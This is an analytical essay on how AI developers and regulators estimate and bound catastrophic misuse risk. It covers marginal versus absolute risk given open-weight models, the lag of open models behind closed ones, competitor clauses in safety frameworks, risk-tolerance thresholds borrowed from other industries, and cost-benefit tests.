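A reviewer can accept a developer's risk rating while finding the developer's evidence for it too weak. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. According to Anthropic, none of them thought Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

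Companies' risk labels are hard to compare because they describe different things. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" refer to what a model can do before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" refers to the risk that remains afterwards. A model could therefore have High capability and pose low risk. The companies also define disaster differently. OpenAI defines "severe harm" partly by numbers of casualties. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and sets no number. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's.

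OpenAI and Anthropic also use words rather than numbers to define adequate safeguards. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and it judged its own February argument strong enough. Anthropic's test concerns an increase in risk, while OpenAI's wording could apply to the total. Neither company says what number would fail its test, so two careful reviewers could accept the same evidence and disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

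### Would numbers mislead more?

The main argument for verbal ratings is that made-up numbers would be worse. Nobody has measured the 2% used above, and the resulting 13% looks more exact than it is. If a developer published such a figure, readers might repeat it without its assumptions, or treat a change from 13% to 11% as progress. Staff would also have an incentive to adjust uncertain inputs until the total fell below a limit.

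A written argument can also include information that a total risk estimate, such as "0.1% a year", leaves out. Anthropic lists developments that would make it reconsider its conclusion, including changes in how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the route to a weapon is. Readers can use this list to judge whether new evidence undermines the argument.

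These are good reasons not to publish a single exact figure, but weaker reasons not to publish a wide range. A developer could say it thinks a route gives an attacker a 0.1% to 5% chance of success, and explain why. The range would show how uncertain the developer is, whereas "unlikely" leaves readers to guess. Ranges can still be too narrow. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's upper estimate for novel weapons, 0.2% a year, is suspiciously low for a threat that the company itself calls highly uncertain. That criticism was possible only because Anthropic had published a number.

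## Risk added when other models are available

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a model released minus the expected harm without it, given everything else an attacker could use. Most of the earlier calculations compared access to a model with access to no AI. That comparison may overstate how much harm one release adds, because attackers can use other models.

Suppose attackers again make ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. A new model would raise that to 0.5%, but only 10% of attackers can bypass its safeguards. Another company has published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. An attempt using it has a 0.3% chance of success. Attackers who can't bypass the new model's safeguards use the open-weight model instead.

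| Expected successes a year | Before the open model existed | With the open model available |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model not released | 10 × 0.1% = 0.010 | 10 × 0.3% = 0.030 |
| Guarded model released | 10 × (10% × 0.5% + 90% × 0.1%) = 0.014 | 10 × (10% × 0.5% + 90% × 0.3%) = 0.032 |
| Added by the guarded model | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The open model halves the guarded model's marginal risk, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards now gains 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4. But total risk more than doubles, from 0.014 to 0.032. A developer's marginal risk can therefore fall because another available model has made the world more dangerous.

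### Choosing the comparison

A new model's added risk should be measured against what attackers can get from other models with those models' own safeguards in place. Suppose the only alternative is a rival's closed model that would also give attackers a 0.5% chance of success, but only 2% of them can bypass its safeguards. If the chances of bypassing the two models' safeguards are independent, the new release adds 0.0039 successes a year, almost as much as if the rival's model didn't exist. Comparing only the models' capabilities would put the added risk at zero, because they are equally capable.

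Capability tests often leave out safeguards on purpose. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with leading American models. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it scored lower than the American models.

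The comparison also depends on which models attackers would choose. If half of them would try only the guarded model, perhaps because it is the one they know, its marginal risk is 0.003 instead of 0.002. Hackers have little financial reason to avoid open models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open models.

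A weaker open model can also make a stronger guarded one more dangerous, because attackers can combine them. Someone might use the open model for most questions and need the guarded model only for the few that the open one can't answer. If needing fewer answers raises the chance of bypassing the safeguards from 10% to 40%, the guarded model adds 0.008 successes a year, four times the original figure.

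### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap in ability may therefore be larger than "four months" suggests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

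The lag of a single model is much less certain than the average lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the real lag would be closer to eight months. Part of that difference could come from how the models are run, because testers often use outside hosting services for open models, and these may degrade their performance.

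In July AISI reported that open models were four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

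These figures compare GLM-5.2 with closed models released by February 2026. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will catch up with those as quickly. The later assessment of Kimi K3 shows part of the gap closing:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
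|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on a test of exploiting browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control over what code runs | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months. The last row of the table matters most for attacks that depend on taking full control of a target. Kimi K3 would be a poor substitute for a closed model in those attacks, even though its average scores have improved.

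None of this measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. To argue that open models already give the same help with biological weapons, a developer would need to test that help directly.

### What a short lag means for safeguards

In the example, releasing the stronger model without safeguards would give every attacker a 0.5% chance of success, for a total of 0.050 expected successes a year. The safeguards keep the total at 0.032, so they prevent 0.018 a year. That benefit ends when someone publishes an equally capable open model, because blocked attackers can then use it instead.

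| Equally capable open model arrives after | Successes prevented over two years |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.006 |
| 7 months | 0.011 |
| More than 2 years | 0.036 |

If an open model catches up after four months, the safeguards provide only a sixth of the benefit they would have provided if none had. Multiplying the first year's benefit by the number of years the model stays on sale would greatly overstate their total benefit.

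Safeguards can still have lasting value if developers put them on each new model. Attackers who rely on open models would then always be at least four months behind. AISI describes this lag as time to prepare, because defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but passing a DNA screening law takes much longer. The lag may also do little to stop a patient attacker, who can start a year-long project now and switch to the better open model when it appears.

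A release can also shorten the lag before an equally capable open model appears. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in its August Risk Report that it speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other companies train models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their own work, Anthropic's research spreads, and its success attracts investment. If releasing the guarded model brings the open model forward by two months, that alone adds about 0.003 expected successes, more than the guarded model adds through bypasses in a year. Comparing the guarded model only with the models available on release day leaves this effect out.

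Publishing a model's weights or having them stolen has a more lasting effect, because the developer can't withdraw the copies or restore safeguards that people have removed.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it considered how much risk they added beyond that of other available models. It could not rely on safeguards, because users could remove them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might, and compared this version with other models.

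OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High capability threshold in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have slightly increased the biological capability available to attackers, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

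The comparison with o3 supports an inability argument, since it suggests that even a determined attacker could not push gpt-oss to the High threshold. Of the two comparisons, only the one with other open models measures marginal risk, because attackers would use those models if OpenAI published nothing, whereas they could not use o3 without its safeguards. Epoch AI's general index is consistent with the result of that comparison. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, and an open model that Alibaba had released 11 days earlier scores 145.8.

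Testing the modified model strengthened the study, because results for the original version would have understated what attackers could get. But the evidence depends on how well OpenAI's own researchers represented future attackers, who can keep improving the published model for years. The comparison also uses existing open models as its baseline, even if their developers published them without a similar test.

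### Clauses about competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to change their required safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

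The condition about overall risk limits what the clause permits. In the example, removing the guarded model's safeguards would raise expected successes from 0.032 to 0.050 a year, so the weaker open model would not justify removing them. If the open model were equally capable, removing the safeguards would add no risk by this calculation, but the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor would still apply.

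Anthropic's clause has changed more. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it also had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

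Anthropic's current policy sets a lower starting standard and makes some of the stronger measures depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

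Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever other companies do. Its promise to meet the higher standards it recommends for the whole industry is now conditional.

Williams and Freund think this is more honest than keeping a promise to pause that Anthropic would probably have broken. They argue that the old promise, combined with its exception, would have given the company an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open about their risks.

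### Reporting both kinds of risk

Anthropic tries to limit the use of marginal arguments by reporting absolute risk as well. Its policy commits it to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors' models already make possible. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because of a marginal argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

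These rules make it harder to justify a risk by pointing to competitors, but Anthropic decides whether the absolute risk is high enough to trigger them. In February, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about known weapons for both kinds of risk, so its case did not depend on what competitors were doing.

Marginal and absolute risk together can still leave out most of the risk that AI adds. In the example, the guarded model's marginal risk is 0.002 successes a year. Its absolute risk is 0.004, assuming every company had the same guarded model and the same attackers could bypass them all. AI actually adds 0.022 a year, because the open model alone accounts for 0.020, which neither figure includes.

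A third option is to measure all AI risk from a fixed starting point. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* recommends defining thresholds as absolute risk above a stated baseline. Its example is a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. With a fixed baseline, a new release can't look safer just because earlier ones raised the risk.

### How small increases add up

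The main objection to marginal reasoning is that each release can look harmless while total risk keeps rising. Suppose three companies publish open-weight models one after another, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last. Each company accepts a release if it adds no more than 0.006 successes a year to what other models already allow.

| Release | Attackers' chance of success | Added by this release | Total added by AI |
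|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | – | 0 |
| First | 0.15% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.20% | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Third | 0.25% | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Each release passes on its own, but together the three add 0.015, two and a half times the limit. Once all three models are available, the first two companies can each say that withdrawing their model would change nothing, since attackers would use the third. Withdrawing the third would remove only 0.005. The marginal risks of the three models now add up to a third of the harm, and no company's estimate includes the other two thirds.

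If the same limit applied to the total risk, the second release would fail. That would stop the total from rising, but it would also let the first company use up most of the allowance by being early. Companies can't easily agree among themselves on who should hold back. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough.

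Developers can reply that one company holding back its model may achieve little. If the third company cancels its release and a fourth publishes an equivalent model two months later, the delay prevents only about 0.0008 successes. Anthropic also argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

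This reply is strongest when a competitor is about to release something equivalent with weaker safeguards. It is weaker when the company's own releases push competitors to move faster, or when its restraint would influence them. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led others to act. They also argue that a company that blames competition for its limits should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

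The reply is also only an argument against pausing alone. It does not justify removing safeguards from a model that is better than anything attackers can freely download. In the first example, those safeguards prevent 0.018 successes a year for as long as the model stays ahead, whether or not any other company uses safeguards.

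## How much remaining risk is acceptable

An estimate of residual risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. In the invented case from the first section, the guarded model adds 0.008 successful attacks a year, or 80 expected deaths a year if each success kills 10,000 people. Two people could accept that estimate and still disagree about release. One might compare the 80 deaths with the lives that the model's medical research could save. The other might object that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people at once, most of whom had never used the model. Better red-teaming wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about how much risk to tolerate.

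Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend setting a limit before anyone estimates the risk, because a company that already knows its estimate has a strong incentive to call it acceptable. But a limit set in advance gives the company a reason to make the estimate come out low. They suggest outside assessors as one remedy. Another is to have each assessor estimate only one step of the attack, so that no assessor controls the total.

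### Ways to set a limit

The simplest rule is a ceiling on expected harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion a year. It treats a rare disaster and frequent small attacks alike if their average harm is the same. Some regulators are more averse to large accidents and use a curve on which the permitted probability falls steeply as deaths rise. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the Dutch nuclear rule is

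highest permitted yearly probability = 0.00001 ÷ N²

The permitted probability falls a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in deaths. This rule permits a 1-in-100,000 chance of ten deaths, but only a 1-in-10-million chance of 100 deaths.

Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples from regulators' documents and a survey by Sandia National Laboratories:

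| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | – |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 1 million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Dutch nuclear power | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion a year | – |
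| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

Anyone who copies a limit from another industry still has to choose which industry. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British rule allows a probability 100,000 times as high as the Swiss rule does.

The right limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. The US regulator of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together. The limit for biological misuse alone should likewise be lower than the limit for all dangers from AI combined.

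Many industries divide risk into three bands. An activity can't go ahead if its risk is above an upper limit, and the operator doesn't have to reduce the risk further if it is below a lower limit. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find this rule vague and think it can lead to excessive caution.

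Few regulators have set risk limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators are an exception. They used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

Other regulators have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Drivers choose that risk and benefit from it, but an attack using an AI model could kill people who had no say in the model's release.

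### One risk under each rule

Suppose a guarded model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic that would cost $16 trillion, including the value of the lives lost. The expected loss is

1% × $16 trillion = $160 billion a year

If the pandemic killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central figure for a successful attack, the model would add 25,000 expected deaths a year. The ceiling and the benefits in this table are also invented:

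| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most $10 billion a year | Fails, at 16 times the limit |
| Dutch nuclear curve | Fails, at about 60 trillion times the limit |
| UK nuclear limits on individual risk | Middle band, so the developer must reduce the risk as far as practicable |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails until the developer has added every safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate |
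| Benefits must exceed expected harm | Passes if benefits are $200 billion a year, fails if they are $100 billion |

To meet the $10 billion ceiling, the chance of a pandemic would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,600 a year. A developer could at least try to argue for a figure like that. The Dutch curve would require a chance of about 1 in 6 quadrillion, which no evidence could establish. The curve was designed for nuclear accidents, and at this scale it would rule out any model that might add to the risk.

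The model's risk looks much less serious under the individual limits because 2.5 million people are a small share of humanity. Averaged over 8 billion people, the model adds about 3 in a million to each person's yearly chance of death. That is above the broadly acceptable level in the British rule but far below the unacceptable level. It would take 32 such models to raise the average person's added risk to the unacceptable level, and the chance of at least one pandemic would then be about 27% a year. A limit on individual risk is therefore a poor safeguard against disasters unless it is combined with a limit on large events.

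Aviation's limit can also support opposite conclusions. If we treat the model as one aircraft that flies all year, a 1% annual risk is about 1 in a million per hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. But for the fleet of 10,000 aircraft in the earlier example, the same limit allows a failure about every eleven years, so 1% a year looks modest. The fleet comparison is misleading because a crash kills hundreds of people at most.

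The rule about practicable measures can require more than cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose extra monitoring would cost $5 billion a year and reduce expected annual loss by $2 billion. It would fail a cost-benefit test, but a regulator might still require it because a cost two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

### What the law requires

European and Californian rules call for developers to assess catastrophic risk but let them decide how much is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, requires signatories to describe and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, including a series of risk tiers and the safeguards they would need at each. In Commitment 4, signatories promise to base the decision to proceed on whether the risk meets those criteria. They must also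 disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence that decision.

A signatory could therefore choose a limit of 1% or 0.001% a year, as long as it justified the choice. The code gives weight to the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, which favours the lower limit but doesn't require it. Developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the relevant rules on 2 August 2026.

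California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, succeeded a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties under the law, none of which requires developers to keep risk below a stated level. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents.

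The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident. The definition sets thresholds for severity but gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. A 1% chance of the $16 trillion pandemic would presumably count, but the developer's duty would be to report it. Anthropic's Risk Reports use the term more narrowly, and the company addresses California's definition in separate documents.

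### Three proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues want companies to set a limit on risk and use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous. Companies would then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities, which are more reliable than risk estimates. In the first section's invented case, suppose a developer will accept 0.005 added successes a year from ten attempts. If 20% of attackers bypass the safeguards, the model can raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.25 percentage points:

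0.005 ÷ (10 × 20%) = 0.25%

If better safeguards reduced the bypass chance to 5%, the model could raise the chance of success by one percentage point and stay within the same tolerance. The developer could therefore release a much more capable model.

Because risk estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues don't want the limit to automatically determine whether a model is released. Exceeding it might instead require the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They also want limits on AI's contribution to risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

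Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, take a stricter view in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and that developers should stop well before they reach one. For biological and similar weapons, they would set the limit where a model becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources. They accept that a novice's access to such knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of using it, but they prefer a cautious limit until someone can estimate that chance reliably.

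They also recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards, arguing that users can easily bypass nearly all of them. Under that rule, a model could fail no matter how low its residual risk was. The claim that safeguards are easy to bypass is weaker than it was in early 2025, at least for Anthropic's classifier guards. Ignoring safeguards makes the most sense for models with published weights.

Raman and colleagues also ask which part of an uncertain estimate should fall within the limit. Righetti estimates a 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic in a scenario with strong AI help, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. If the limit were 2%, the central estimate would fall within it even though the range extends well above it. The Berkeley group would treat such an overlap as a reason to collect more data. Larger trials could reduce the uncertainty about uplift, but not about the number of attempts.

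In a later paper, Jackson and colleagues at the same centre argue that thresholds should be numerical, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. Google's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving an amount. Jackson and colleagues found no set of thresholds that everyone accepts as authoritative.

SaferAI's *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. It leaves the level of tolerance to policymakers and democratic debate. The paper examines nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers can't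 yet give such guarantees for AI because they don't understand well enough how their AI systems work, so the paper calls for research into systems that can be proven safe.

### Subtracting the benefits

The abilities that make a model dangerous can also help defenders. Such a model might speed up work on vaccines and early detection of outbreaks, or find software flaws so that programmers can fix them. One way to account for this is to subtract expected harm from expected benefit. If the model in the pandemic example has expected benefits of $200 billion a year and expected harm of $160 billion, its net expected benefit is $40 billion a year.

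Koessler and colleagues think benefits should influence where the limit is set. They read the usual guidance in other industries to mean that benefits cannot justify a risk above its limit. The Berkeley group agrees that benefits cannot justify such a risk, and wants regulators to provide guidance on how to weigh benefits when a risk is below the limit.

Vaccine research can offset a lot of harm because it also reduces the damage from natural pandemics. Suppose a natural pandemic of the same size has a 2% chance of happening each year. Misuse of the model adds another 1%, which brings the expected loss to $480 billion a year. Research that cut the damage from every pandemic by 10% would save $48 billion a year, less than the $160 billion that misuse adds. The research would have to cut the damage by a third to offset the loss from misuse.

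The protection would also have to arrive in time. An attacker can start using the model on the day of release, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. In this example, misuse costs $1.6 trillion over ten years. Suppose the model's research eventually halves the damage from pandemics. If that protection is ready after one year, it saves about $2.2 trillion by the end of the decade. If it takes five years, it saves $1.2 trillion, which is less than misuse costs.

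Raman and colleagues observe that new physical defences against biological weapons often take longer and cost more than software patches, and suggest drawing a firm line earlier for such weapons than for cyberattacks. But even for software, the harm depends on whether flaws are fixed before attackers can use the model. In a hypothetical case, a model can find 1,000 flaws. Without it, attackers would eventually exploit 2% of them at a cost of $20 million each, or $400 million in total. With it, they would exploit 5% of the flaws that remain unfixed.

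| Flaws fixed before attackers get the model | Cost of attacks | Change due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $300 million | $100 million saved |
| 30% | $700 million | $300 million lost |

The same model can reduce or increase the damage, depending on how much of a head start defenders get. A software flaw also remains exploitable until users install the fix, so finding it quickly isn't enough.

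### Compared with what?

Showing that benefits exceed harm is not enough if another option would do better. In the pandemic example, the developer could offer the model only to vetted researchers. Suppose that would keep 80% of the benefit and 10% of the harm:

| Option | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | $160 billion | $16 billion | $144 billion |
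| Public release | $200 billion | $160 billion | $40 billion |

Public release is better than no release, but vetted access is better still, because opening the model to everyone instead of only vetted researchers adds $40 billion in benefits and $144 billion in harm. This conclusion depends on how well vetting works. If many of the most valuable discoveries came from people who would never have applied, and vetted access kept only 20% of the benefit, its net value would be $24 billion and public release would be better. Exempting specialists from the public version's strict safeguards can also preserve much of the benefit for them.

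Other models may provide many of the same benefits. If researchers could get $150 billion of the $200 billion from a rival's model, this release would add only $50 billion. A developer that subtracts the harm attackers could do with other models should also subtract the benefits those models could provide. Counting only the added harm but all of the benefit would make almost any release look worthwhile.

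Even a large net benefit can leave most people worse off. Divided equally among 8 billion people, the expected harm of $160 billion is $20 each. If all $200 billion in benefits went to the richest billion people, each would gain a net $180 a year, while the other seven billion would each lose $20. The winners could compensate the losers in theory, but no company could pay $16 trillion after a pandemic. Raman and colleagues note that the same physical damage can also be much harder for a poor country to absorb. Some existing rules protect people who would otherwise bear too much of the risk, such as the stricter limits on American oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons.

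### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It argued that the risks were low and that remaining a leading AI company allowed it to do things it couldn't do otherwise, but it gave no total for the costs or the benefits.

Anthropic described three kinds of benefit. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as its research tools, which it reported more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy. And it can inform governments about AI with the credibility of a company that builds it. Anthropic tried to count only the benefits it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right comparison. It said this part of its reasoning would matter more if the risks rose.

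The company also said it doesn't know whether speeding up other developers does more harm than good, and acknowledged that this weakens the argument. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also help democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states. When nobody knows whether such a large effect is a benefit or a harm, an estimate that total benefits exceed total harms deserves little weight.

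The test is also too broad to justify any particular release. Most of the benefits Anthropic lists come from its position as a leading company, and it might keep that position while delaying one model or restricting who can use it. Some of the benefits are debatable. Anthropic counts its advice to policymakers and its support for SB 53 as benefits, though Williams and Freund wanted it to campaign harder. Anthropic itself judged that the benefits were worth the risk, and it earns the revenue.

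### Who should decide

Developers currently choose most of their own risk limits, and there are practical arguments for this. They know the most about their models and can change a decision within hours. A fixed legal limit could quickly become outdated or rest on estimates too poor to enforce. But developers get much of the gain from a release, while outsiders bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. If developers set different limits, the least cautious one also determines much of the total risk.

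Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit because their incentives are closer to the public's. A regulator can apply one limit to every company, and can set it for the industry's combined risk so that many small increases don't go unnoticed. Governments may also have intelligence about attackers that developers lack. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, though a third party need not be a government.

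Regulators would need the expertise to check companies' estimates. The experts who led the drafting of the code for the European Commission wanted 100 staff in the safety unit of its AI Office, and warned that competition for qualified people is intense. National regulators also have limited authority abroad, yet a pandemic started using one country's model can kill people everywhere, including those whose governments had no part in deciding how much risk to accept.

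The case for involving the public is that choosing a risk limit depends on values as well as expertise. A virologist can estimate how many people a pandemic would kill, but has no special authority to decide how many expected deaths a medical advance is worth. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in the 1980s. Consultation could settle questions that a regulator needs answered before setting a limit, such as how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones, and whether benefits to some people can justify risks to others. It can't produce a precise limit, since few people have a settled view on whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 is tolerable.

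SaferAI's procedure could have the public debate those questions, a regulator turn the answers into a limit, and developers supply risk estimates for auditors to check. Setting this up would take time, and companies are already releasing models. Until a regulator sets a limit, a developer could publish the one it uses, along with the benefits it counted and the alternatives it rejected. Outsiders could then challenge the limit separately from the risk estimate.
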